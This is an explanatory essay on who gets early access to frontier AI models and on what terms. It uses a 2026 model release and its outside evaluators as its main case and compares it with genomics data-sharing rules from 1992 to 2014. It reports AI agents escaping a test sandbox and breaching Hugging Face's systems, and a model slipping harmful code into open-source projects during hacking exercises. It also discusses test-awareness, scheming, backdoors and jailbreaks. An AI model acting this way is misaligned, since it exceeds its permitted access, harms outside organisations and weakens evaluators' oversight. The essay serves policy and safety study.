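# Early access to new frontier AI models: who gets it and on what terms

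## What early access is and who wants it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually a large language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Early access means selected outsiders can use such a model, or a version of it, before the public can. Some test it for dangers. Others use it to fix their own software before attackers get the same tool, or to build products.

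Early access predates the current worry about it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners along the way. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the restricted releases of 2026 consolidate that approach more than they break with it. That seems right about the method, but the value of being early has changed a great deal because the 2026 models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploit them.

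### From training to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI documented the model's path in some detail. The main source is the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's own staff were the first to get access to its model Astra, and they got it in stages. Before anyone inside the company could use it for work, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which is roughly a test of whether a model stays within what its users intend. Employees then had restricted use of it for a period before they could use it widely as a coding agent. Automated monitors watched every session in which the model used tools, and paged a person who could stop it.

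OpenAI had a new reason for this caution after its models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing, in July and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of its internal cybersecurity scale, at which a model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company slowed the release to add more testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

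Outside testers also had access to Astra before launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it through simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left an internet connection open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

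Several safety evaluators, outside bodies that test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and report on it, worked on other questions. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, Irregular measured hacking ability, and SecureBio checked whether the safeguards blocked dangerous biology requests. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to answer requests it is meant to refuse.

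The researchers who get early access are mostly those who run public benchmarks. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes its results on a reasoning test. The announcement also includes comments from commercial partners: the legal AI company Harvey on its "early testing", the trading firm Jane Street on its internal coding benchmarks, and Cognition on building Astra into its coding agent on launch day. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to 4o4-ai's summary of that model's system card.

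On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get access over the next few days.

No rule requires this sequence. In June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers on the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

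### What each group wants, and what it could do

A developer's staff want a better tool for their own work. Harm can occur at this stage without a malicious person, as the Hugging Face breach involving OpenAI showed. Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of other organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports Anthropic's explanation that the test machines had a working internet connection after a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner.

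Governments want to see what a model can do before their adversaries have it. The United States has gone furthest, with an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary federal vetting for up to thirty days before release. A government with early access could keep the software flaws it finds for its own use, or pressure the developer. RUSI is particularly worried about such pressure, because a state can later require access that a company first offered voluntarily.

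Safety evaluators mostly want time. Apollo had Astra for three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the window was so short. Evaluators who see only a near-final version also have to trust the developer about the final one. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that AISI could not run the tests to verify them.

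The evaluators are themselves a risk, even when they are entirely honest. Irregular's work with Astra produced successful attacks on unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and until the makers of those products fix them, Irregular's files are worth stealing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, sort the dangers of outside testing into seven categories:

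- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what a tester sees
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that outlives the test

Most of these would apply to any early user, though a tester with deep access can do more damage than a customer who can only chat with the model.

Researchers want early access so they can study the model and publish their findings. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that too little access delays safety research, perhaps during the years when models are still safe enough to study easily. They also acknowledge that releasing more about a model's workings may make it easier to jailbreak.

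Security partners want early access so that they have time to patch. OpenAI limited Astra to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In OpenAI's own laboratory, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. At that pace, a head start of a few days is useful but short, since defenders who find a flaw still have to get a fix onto everyone's machines. OpenAI's threat model also includes the case where someone steals a defender's account and uses the model to find the same flaws.

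Commercial partners want a product ready on launch day, or an edge over competitors who have to wait. Jane Street reported that Astra did clearly better than its predecessor on evaluations of "trading intuition". Nothing suggests that the firm traded on its early access, but other trading firms might understandably object to it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says that membership of the US "trusted partner" programme, which admits companies to advanced models before release, may be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

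The public wants the model soon but also wants someone to have checked it. These wishes conflict because each extra day given to testers or defenders makes everyone else wait another day.

### Kinds of access

Kembery and colleagues break access down into which part of the model the developer shares, what the recipient may do with that part, and who the recipient is. Two organisations given early access to the same model at the same time may therefore have very different kinds of access.

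Hurel and colleagues use the term "black-box access" for the ordinary interface, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. Testers can catch a good deal of bad behaviour this way, but they can't easily explain it because they see what the model did and have to guess why.

A reduced-safeguard model refuses fewer requests than the public version and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, for approved people and organisations. It did the same with an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

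OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Blue, and its published figures show how much the safeguards matter. Ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that demonstrates a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. The organisations that received Astra on 3 September got it with the full public safeguards rather than Daybreak Blue, so their only advantage was earlier access.

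Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the user picks. Evaluators use it to find out what a determined misuser could get from a model. Developers are wary of offering it because it can also erode the refusals they trained into the model.

Reasoning traces are the text a model produces while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. Developers often show customers only a summary. The full trace can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo read Astra's traces and found that at the highest effort setting the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples, so its good behaviour may partly have been a response to the test. Apollo did not have the traces for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

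Weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Someone with access to read them can study the model's inner workings directly. If they can also copy the weights, they can run the model indefinitely without the developer monitoring its use, and no one can recall the copy.

Internal documents include design rationales, unpublished test results and threat models, which are the developer's written scenarios of how an attacker might use the system. OpenAI kept its detailed biological scenarios out of the Astra card because they might help an attacker, but showed them to selected third parties for comment. A leak of such documents could do harm even if the model stayed secure.

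These differences also affect what anyone can conclude from an early test. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that testing Fable 5 without its safeguards measures a model the public cannot use, while a score obtained with them can become outdated because Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time. An early result is of little use unless the tester reports the exact version and settings.

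### Priority windows, embargoes and affiliate privilege

A priority window is the period in which a chosen group has a model or dataset and others do not. The Daybreak organisations had a priority window for Astra from 3 September until ordinary subscribers got the model.

An embargo bars people from publishing or announcing something they already have until a set time. For example, a benchmark group with early access to a new model might finish scoring it on Monday but have agreed not to publish the results until the model launches at noon on Thursday.

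Affiliate privilege is earlier or fuller access that someone receives because of a tie to the producer, such as funding, membership or a contract. For example, a cloud company would have affiliate privilege if it got a model a month before its rivals because it had invested in the developer. In real cases, the reason for access is harder to identify. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers among the first users of their strongest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Those companies may have been included because of their contracts or because large companies run a lot of software that needs defending, and the list of names alone isn't enough to tell which.

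### Why compare AI with genomics

In the 1990s, the laboratories sequencing the human genome had data that they hadn't finished analysing and that other scientists badly wanted. Releasing it immediately might let a rival publish the main findings first, but withholding it would delay everyone else's work. The laboratories and their funders therefore set written rules for who could use which data and when, beginning with the Bermuda Principles of 1996, and revised them when they stopped working well. AI developers now have to decide who may use valuable unreleased models first, and they have far less in writing. The comparison is imperfect, because an early user of genome data might scoop a colleague or, with some kinds of data, expose a patient's identity, whereas an early user of Astra might break into a bank's computer systems. A developer can also switch off a model that it hosts, which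 is impossible with a dataset that others have downloaded.

In either field, an arrangement for early access has to settle an order, a record and some means of enforcement.

The order of access covers who gets a new model first, how long they have it before others do, and who decides, which is disputed. CNBC's sources said in July 2026 that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use the latest models, while a White House official told the network that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

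The record covers both what is written down about who had which version, when and on what terms, and who may read it. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Enforcement covers what happens when an early user breaks the terms, and how anyone would find out. OpenAI can put an account under closer monitoring, restrict what it can do, or ban it. These measures work on customers who reach the model through OpenAI's own systems, but not against copied weights or an evaluator's leaked notes.

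## How genomics agreements divided early use of data

Scientists have traditionally shared their data when they publish their findings, sometimes years after collecting the data, according to legal scholar Jorge Contreras's *Prepublication Data Release, Latency, and Genome Commons* (2010). Over about twenty years, the people who ran and funded genome research cut that wait to a day, found that this caused problems, and lengthened it again for some kinds of data.

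In *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* (2010), Contreras distinguishes two delays. Knowledge latency is the time between producing data and letting others see them. Rights latency is the time until others may use and publish on the data freely. If a laboratory puts its data online a day after producing them but asks others to hold back their papers for a year, its knowledge latency is one day and its rights latency is one year.

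### The six-month limit of 1992

The Human Genome Project was the publicly funded international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) paid for it.

The rule their researchers worked under at first isn't entirely clear. Washington University in St. Louis' summary of Contreras's work, *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*, gives a delay of 12 to 18 months between producing data and having to release them. A meeting report in the archives of Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggests a looser rule. NIH expected researchers to share data when they published, and it had to rely on "community consensus and peer pressure" until it had more specific guidelines.

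On 7 December 1992 a joint committee of the NIH and DOE approved a limit on how long researchers could hold data before releasing it. The agencies' advisers called six months from generation to public release "a reasonable maximum in almost all cases", according to the text printed in Human Genome News' *NIH, DOE Guidelines Encourage Sharing of Data, Resources* (1993). They wanted faster sharing to speed up research and avoid duplicated work, but they allowed up to six months because researchers needed time to check their data and to gain "some scientific advantage from the effort they have invested". They also thought that some discoveries might need patent protection before anyone would develop them.

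In effect, each laboratory had priority on its own data for up to six months. Grant applicants who expected to produce a lot of data had to describe how and when they would share it. The agencies made this plan a condition of the grant and would review compliance before providing continuation funding.

### The Bermuda Principles of 1996

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity and one of the main funders of the Human Genome Project, brought about 50 scientists and administrators to Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. They agreed that human DNA sequence from large, publicly minded centres should be "freely available and in the public domain".

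*Genomic data sharing*, a 2025 comment in a genetics journal, reprints the main wording. Centres were to release sequence assemblies (longer stretches pieced together from many short reads) as soon as possible. Some centres would release assemblies of more than 1,000 DNA letters automatically every day. Centres were to send finished sequence, with notes on what it contained, to the public databases immediately.

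The 24-hour deadline for which the agreement is usually remembered came from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that funded the sequencing. According to a later policy statement (NHGRI, 2003), the institute adopted the deadline in April 1997 only for its own large-scale grantees and for assemblies of at least 2,000 letters.

The agreement's stated reason for the hurry was to stop large centres "establishing a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information". A handful of laboratories were about to receive most of the money for sequencing, so they would see nearly everything first. Even a few months alone with the data would let them find the interesting genes, publish on them and perhaps patent them. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes the agreement as ruling out any privileged "first sight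 or use", and adds that the participants pledged not to seek patents. Releasing the data helped enforce that pledge, since nobody can patent information that is already public.

It is harder to judge how much the fear of privilege drove the meeting. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the fullest history of the agreement, argues that concern about gene patents mattered a great deal. John Sulston, a British biologist who led much of the UK's sequencing, wrote the first version of the principles on a whiteboard. *The Bermuda Triangle* records that this version did not explicitly mention the size of laboratories. The point about large centres appeared in the meeting's report and then in press releases that April.

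Some groups left Bermuda worried that their governments or institutions would refuse to allow daily release. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned policies on publicly funded research that conflicted with it, and each needed an exception. NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded 90% of the human sequencing, so any country that wanted to stay in the project had to accept their terms. By 1998 the project had extended the principles to the other species it was sequencing, including yeast, the fruit fly and the mouse.

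### Why daily release worked

Maxson Jones and colleagues trace daily release to the small group of biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*. From the 1970s, these biologists shared unfinished maps of the worm's cells and genes with one another well before publication. Sulston and the American biologist Robert Waterston kept up the habit when they moved on to human DNA.

The worm biologists released data early for practical reasons. When several laboratories divide up one genome, each needs to know what the others have finished, or two of them may spend weeks on the same stretch. Journal articles are too slow for this. Early release also lets other people spot mistakes while the original laboratory can still fix them easily, and it shows the project's managers who is falling behind. So a centre that released its data each night benefited from the other centres' releases. I suspect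 this encouraged compliance at least as much as any appeal to the public good, though the historians don't try to separate the two.

Existing systems made sharing data easier. Since the 1980s, three public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, had arranged to copy one another's DNA sequences, and by the mid-1990s well-equipped laboratories could upload data daily over the internet.

The evidence that centres met the deadline is weaker than the rule's reputation suggests. Maxson Jones and colleagues write that investigators released their sequences "presumably within 24 h", and describe the principles as "aspirational and flexible" in practice. They also say that the main funding countries had "at least ostensibly" allowed their scientists to comply by 1998. The history does show that six countries put an enormous amount of sequence into public databases long before publication,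 while companies such as Celera restricted access to their sequences.

### From a publication limit to good manners: 2000 to 2003

The 24-hour rule applied to assemblies, but a new method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing soon delayed those until late in a project. A laboratory using this method breaks the entire genome into random fragments and reads them all before piecing them together, so it could follow the rule and still release nothing useful for a long time.

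NHGRI responded in December 2000 by requiring weekly release of the raw reads. It recognised that this exposed the producers much more than before, because a rival with good software could now assemble the genome first. It therefore allowed a condition that nobody else could publish a complete assembly or another large-scale analysis of the reads before the producers had published theirs. Anyone could use the reads for any other purpose. The condition had no end date, so a slow producer could delay other groups' large-scale papers indefinitely.

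Few people noticed this until early 2002, when scientists began arguing about whether producers should be able to limit the use of genomes already in public databases. The Wellcome Trust called a meeting of about 40 people in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on 14 and 15 January 2003. They included producers and users of sequence data, database staff, journal editors and funders.

The resulting Fort Lauderdale Agreement, published in the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and extended them to all sequence data, including raw reads. It also covered "community resource projects", which are set up mainly to produce data or materials for others to use.

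The agreement divides responsibility among the three parties:

- Funders should require free and unrestricted release as a condition of the grant, make sure it happens, and pay for the producers to do a first analysis of their own data.
- Producers should release good data immediately, and should publish a description of the project at the start, with a timeline and the analyses they plan to do.
- Users should cite the producers, and should respect their interest in publishing the first major paper on the data.

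The last of these is only a request. The attendees acknowledged that they could not guarantee that producers would publish first without imposing restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. They expected some users to behave badly and said producers should accept this as "a necessary risk". The next month, NHGRI proposed a policy under which all deposited data would be available "for all to use without restriction".

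Producers lost the formal right to go first that they had in December 2000, and got an appeal to scientific etiquette in its place. NHGRI justified this by arguing that large sequencing centres were central and faced relatively little direct competition. That argument was plausible for a few big centres with secure funding, but it is harder to apply to other scientists.

### The 2007 policy on patients' data

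By the middle of the decade, much of the interest in genomics had moved from sequencing one human genome to comparing many. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a certain disease or trait. The data therefore concern identifiable patients. NIH held that technology already made it feasible to identify someone from their raw genetic and medical data, even with the name removed.

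NIH (2007) published a policy on such studies on 28 August, after receiving 196 written comments and holding a public meeting. The policy, which was to take effect on 25 January 2008, set up a central database and put the individual-level data under controlled access. Each person had to apply for a stated purpose and sign an agreement, and a committee of federal staff reviewed each request. Successful applicants promised, among other things, not to try to identify anyone and not to pass the data on. NIH would publish their names, affiliations and approved projects.

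NIH strongly encouraged producers to submit the detailed data as soon as they had finished checking them. Approved users could start work once NIH released the data, but for up to twelve months only the producers could publish. NIH counted even conference talks and blog posts as publication. The period began the day the dataset became available in the database, and NIH promised to display the end date prominently. Producers could waive part of the period, and individual NIH institutes could set a shorter one.

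The original proposal had been nine months. Scientists complained that this was too little time to analyse such complex data, so NIH extended it to a year. It refused to go further because a long period would undermine the purpose of sharing. In The Scientist's *NIH genetic database "a good start"*, the psychiatrist Pablo Gejman said even a year was tight.

The 2007 policy let approved outsiders see the data at once, whereas under the 1992 guidelines they could wait up to six months. They were under an embargo on publishing, but in the meantime they could use the data to choose their next experiment, test a hunch or prepare a paper.

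*A Double-Edged Sword* (Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,200 investigators used data from 304 studies under the policy and produced over 900 publications. It's hard to say how many of those papers would have appeared anyway, perhaps through private collaborations, but sharing on that scale would have been difficult to arrange one request at a time.

### The Toronto statement of 2009

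In May 2009 Genome Canada and other funders held a workshop in Toronto, partly because many scientists outside the big sequencing centres did not know the earlier rules in any detail. The participants wanted to extend early release to other large biological datasets, such as those on proteins and chemical structures. But they thought release at publication was enough for a project testing a particular hypothesis.

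The genomics agreements mainly narrowed what data producers could reserve for themselves. A producer who wanted to publish first should say so early, in a citable statement or "marker paper" describing the data and the planned analyses. The protected period should cover only "global" analyses, meaning analyses of the whole dataset, and should ideally end within a year. Other people could publish on anything else at any time. For example, a biologist studying one pig gene could publish straight away, but one who wanted to describe the whole pig genome should first talk to the people who sequenced it.

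The pig example matches a real case, in which the Swine Genome Sequencing Consortium published a marker paper, *Pig genome sequence*, to set out its plans for analysis and publication. The Toronto participants could not force others to do the same, and mostly looked to funders, journal editors and peer reviewers to apply pressure.

### The 2014 NIH policy

On 27 August 2014, NIH released the Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which replaced its 2007 policy and dropped the publication embargo. NIH (2014) explained that users had found the embargo dates difficult to track, especially when one dataset had several for different types of data, which meant users could break the rules without meaning to.

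In place of the embargo, NIH let producers keep most human data to themselves for longer. It would release the data six months after the producers had cleaned them and begun to submit them. NIH estimated that producers typically reached that point about three months after generating the data, so outsiders would wait roughly nine months. Approved users could then publish whenever they liked. Under the draft described in BioCentury's *NIH publishes draft policy on genomic data sharing*, NIH would release the data sooner if a journal accepted the producers' first paper within those six months.

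Data from animals and other non-human organisms generally had to be released by the time of first publication, which was close to the practice in genomics before 1992. Individual NIH institutes could ask for faster release.

Many public comments on the draft asked for 12 or 18 months before release. Others objected that six months was already too long and that NIH was abandoning the Bermuda Principles. These critics had a point, since the policy returned to the 1992 idea of a priority window for the data's producer, with a longer window for human data.

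### The two delays compared

The table shows Contreras's two delays under each of these rules. Rights latency starts on the day of release, so the sum of the two delays is the total time before an outsider may publish. A patent could lengthen rights latency under any of these rules.

| Rule | Knowledge latency | Rights latency after release |
|---|---|---|
| US practice before 1992 | 12–18 months, or until publication | 0 days |
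| NIH–DOE guidelines, 1992 | Up to 6 months | 0 days |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996, as NHGRI applied them in 1997 | 1 day | 0 days |
| NHGRI rule for shotgun data, 2000 | 7 days for raw reads | 0 days for most uses; until the producers' first paper for whole-genome analyses |
| Fort Lauderdale Agreement, 2003, as NHGRI proposed to apply it | 1 day for most assemblies; 7 days for raw reads | 0 days, with a request to respect the producers' plans |
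| NIH policy on association studies, 2007 | As long as quality checks take | Up to 12 months |
| Toronto statement, 2009 | Before publication, with no set number of days | Up to about 12 months for global analyses; 0 days for others |
| NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy, 2014 (most human data) | About 9 months | 0 days for approved research |

Contreras uses the two delays as part of a method for designing such rules, which he calls latency analysis. It has three steps:

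1. Identify the groups with a stake in the data.
2. Work out what each group wants from the policy.
3. Adjust the two delays until the groups can live with the result.

The 2007 policy's designers faced more conflicting demands than the people in Bermuda did. These came from the scientists who produced the data, the scientists who wanted to use them, NIH as the funder, and the patients who had given their DNA.

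*Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras 2010) identifies five aims of genomics policy: coordinating the project, advancing science, limiting patents and other restrictions, protecting the people whose data are involved, and preserving the data producers' chance to publish first. Data users and NIH cared most about advancing science, and NIH also wanted to discourage patents that would block research. Data producers wanted to publish first, and patients presumably wanted treatments and privacy.

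For the third step, NIH kept knowledge latency short, which helped users, and set rights latency at up to twelve months, which helped producers. Neither delay protected patients' privacy, because a genome is as identifiable after a year as on the first day, so NIH needed controlled access for that. The main limit of the method seems to me to be that it works well for deciding when people get something but helps little in deciding who should get it at all.

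#### What the change in 2014 did to a rival

To see how the delays interact, suppose a team generates its data in month 0 and takes three months to clean them. A rival group needs *a* months to get permission, analyse the data and write a paper.

Under the 2007 policy, the data come out in month 3 and the embargo ends in month 15. The rival can therefore publish in month 3 + *a* or month 15, whichever is later. Under the 2014 policy, the data come out in month 9 with no embargo, so the rival can publish in month 9 + *a*.

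| Time the rival needs (*a*) | Publishes under 2007 policy | Publishes under 2014 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 12 |
| 6 months | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| 12 months | Month 15 | Month 21 |

So the end of the embargo helped fast groups and hurt slow ones, with the dividing line at six months. Many groups were probably slow. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a survey of genetic epidemiologists, found that 75% of those who had received data from the NIH database got them within five months. The other quarter waited longer than that before they could begin.

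Under the 2007 terms, the producers' protection ended on a fixed date, but from 2014 it depended on how long their rivals took to analyse the data, so it shrinks as analysis gets faster.

People who want to use the data without publishing anything care only about the first delay. For them the 2014 policy was simply worse, by about six months. (A company that wants a new AI model so it can patch its software is in the same position.)

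In 2010, Contreras argued in Scientific American's *When should a scientist's data be liberated for all to see?* that the embargo gave data producers a "head start" on their papers while everyone else could still use the data. He is right, provided that people know when embargoes end and keep to those dates. NIH found that people had trouble knowing the dates.

### Did the producers lose credit?

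Scientists get jobs and grants largely based on their papers, so a rival who publishes first can harm their careers. Besides the concern about fairness, Contreras raises a practical one, that scientists will contribute less data if the terms favour users too heavily.

The objection is most persuasive for medical studies. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* (2010) points out that finding patients, persuading them to take part and examining them is harder than reading their DNA, and researchers have often done most of this work before any genetic data exist. A twelve-month clock that starts when the data reach the database doesn't count those earlier years. It also disadvantages teams outside the United States that can't analyse their data as quickly as well-resourced American ones.

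Many geneticists seem to have shared this view. In the survey, 56% of respondents disagreed that the embargo was long enough. I wouldn't put too much weight on that figure, since only 27% of the society's members replied and only 24% of those had ever contributed data to the database. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

Supporters of early release reply that scooping has done little damage in practice. Participants in Toronto reported that outsiders had published many papers using data released early, and that these had rarely affected the producers' own later papers. Conversations between the two sides had often led to coordinated publication. Supporters could also point out that other scientists had used the early data to publish new information on 30 disease genes before the draft human genome came out.

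This is reasonable evidence about large reference projects, because a paper on one disease gene doesn't diminish the work of the team that publishes the whole genome. It is less reassuring for a clinical team whose main result is a list of genes linked to one disease, because a rival with the same data could publish that list. The reports in Toronto also came from people involved enough in data sharing to attend a workshop on it, so they aren't evidence about scientists who kept their data to themselves.

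More recent rules have tended to give producers more time than Bermuda did. Under its general data-sharing policy, in force since January 2023, NIH asks researchers to share data by the first publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first. *The European Reference Genome Atlas* describes a pilot project to sequence European species. Each team immediately uploads its data to an internal repository open to all project members, but can keep the data out of public archives until its first publication, for up to two years. This gives members the kind of early access that the scientists in Bermuda had tried to rule out.

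## Terms for safety evaluators

Safety evaluators usually get access to a new AI model for days or, at best, a few weeks, whereas geneticists complained that nine months was too short to analyse complex data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that access is at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

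A hurried or shallow test can produce a false negative, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability and the developer may release the model with weak safeguards. It can also produce a false positive, in which the evaluator overstates the danger, which could hold back a useful model needlessly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators would make fewer errors of both kinds with deeper access to the model, more information about it and more time.

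### What evaluators need

In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and basic attacks but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed. If a software bug stops a model from opening a file it needs, for example, a tester in a hurry may record that the model can't do the task, when a few more days would have been enough to find the bug.

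Short tests can also miss rare behaviour. When clearly told to stay offline, Astra acted maliciously in 2 of AISI's 500 runs. If the true rate is 0.4%, a team with time for only 100 runs would have a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of seeing no malicious action. That chance falls to 13% with 500 runs and 2% with 1,000.

The model under test should also be close to the one the public will get. An early version may lack abilities that the final one has, so tests would miss them. It may also lack safeguards that the developer adds later, which makes the release look more dangerous than it is. AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards it could not verify. But evaluators also need time, and a four-week test has to start on a version that will be four weeks old at launch unless the developer stops changing the model. One compromise would be to let evaluators do most of their work on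 an early version and then give them a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Evaluators who test only the final version of a model can also miss signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), citing work by Apollo, reports that these signs can increase during training and then disappear from view, perhaps because the model has stopped writing the relevant reasoning down. To see them, an evaluator would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

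Evaluators need a reduced-safeguard model as well as the public one, because otherwise they can mistake a refusal for an inability. Ordinary Astra completed far fewer exploit requests than Daybreak Blue, so someone who tested only ordinary Astra might conclude that it was bad at hacking, and people might believe that until somebody found a jailbreak. Evaluators who test only the reduced-safeguard version learn nothing about how well the public safeguards work.

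Technical information helps evaluators work out why they got a result. For example, a model may decline a question because of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and a tester who can't read the prompt may think the model doesn't know the answer. Evaluators also want to compare their results with the developer's. OpenAI once gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. This was of some use, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Anthropic shared more in 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

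Finally, evaluators need some freedom to follow up on things they didn't expect. In July and August 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that had breached Hugging Face. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. OpenAI agreed to more visits, so the investigation took six days on site instead of two. Under the original terms, the evaluators would have had to draw conclusions from data they already doubted.

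### Three levels of access

The January paper by Charnock and colleagues combines these needs into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is black-box access, through prompts and outputs. AL2 is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to fine-tune it. AL3 is white-box access, with a full view of activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers passing through the model as it runs, and gradients show how small changes inside it would alter the result.

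| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, reasoning traces, checkpoints, a reduced-safeguard version, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how well the filters work | Technical settings, detailed descriptions of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
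| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Log-probabilities show the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use them to read off the chance of a short answer directly, instead of estimating it from outputs, which might take hundreds of runs. They are less useful for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of choices.

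One kind of access can only partly make up for the lack of another. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find from the outside, even with all the documents. A tester with three days won't have time to read many internal reports.

AL1 is more demanding than it may sound. It includes a reduced-safeguard model and 20 business days of access, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators longer. They also found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Parts of AL2 have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters produced.

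The last row of the table is the paper's own interpretation of the EU Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper acknowledges that others may read the Code differently.

### What the EU Code requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk", such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The text in *AI Act Documents* requires companies that sign the code to have independent outside evaluators test these models, as well as running their own tests.

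To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. It must also know the relevant field, have proper security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

The developer owes the evaluator several things in return:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internals, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards
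- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- enough computing power and engineering help, partly so that someone can fix bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and evaluation methods. A developer that allows five days hasn't automatically broken the Code, but it would need a good explanation.

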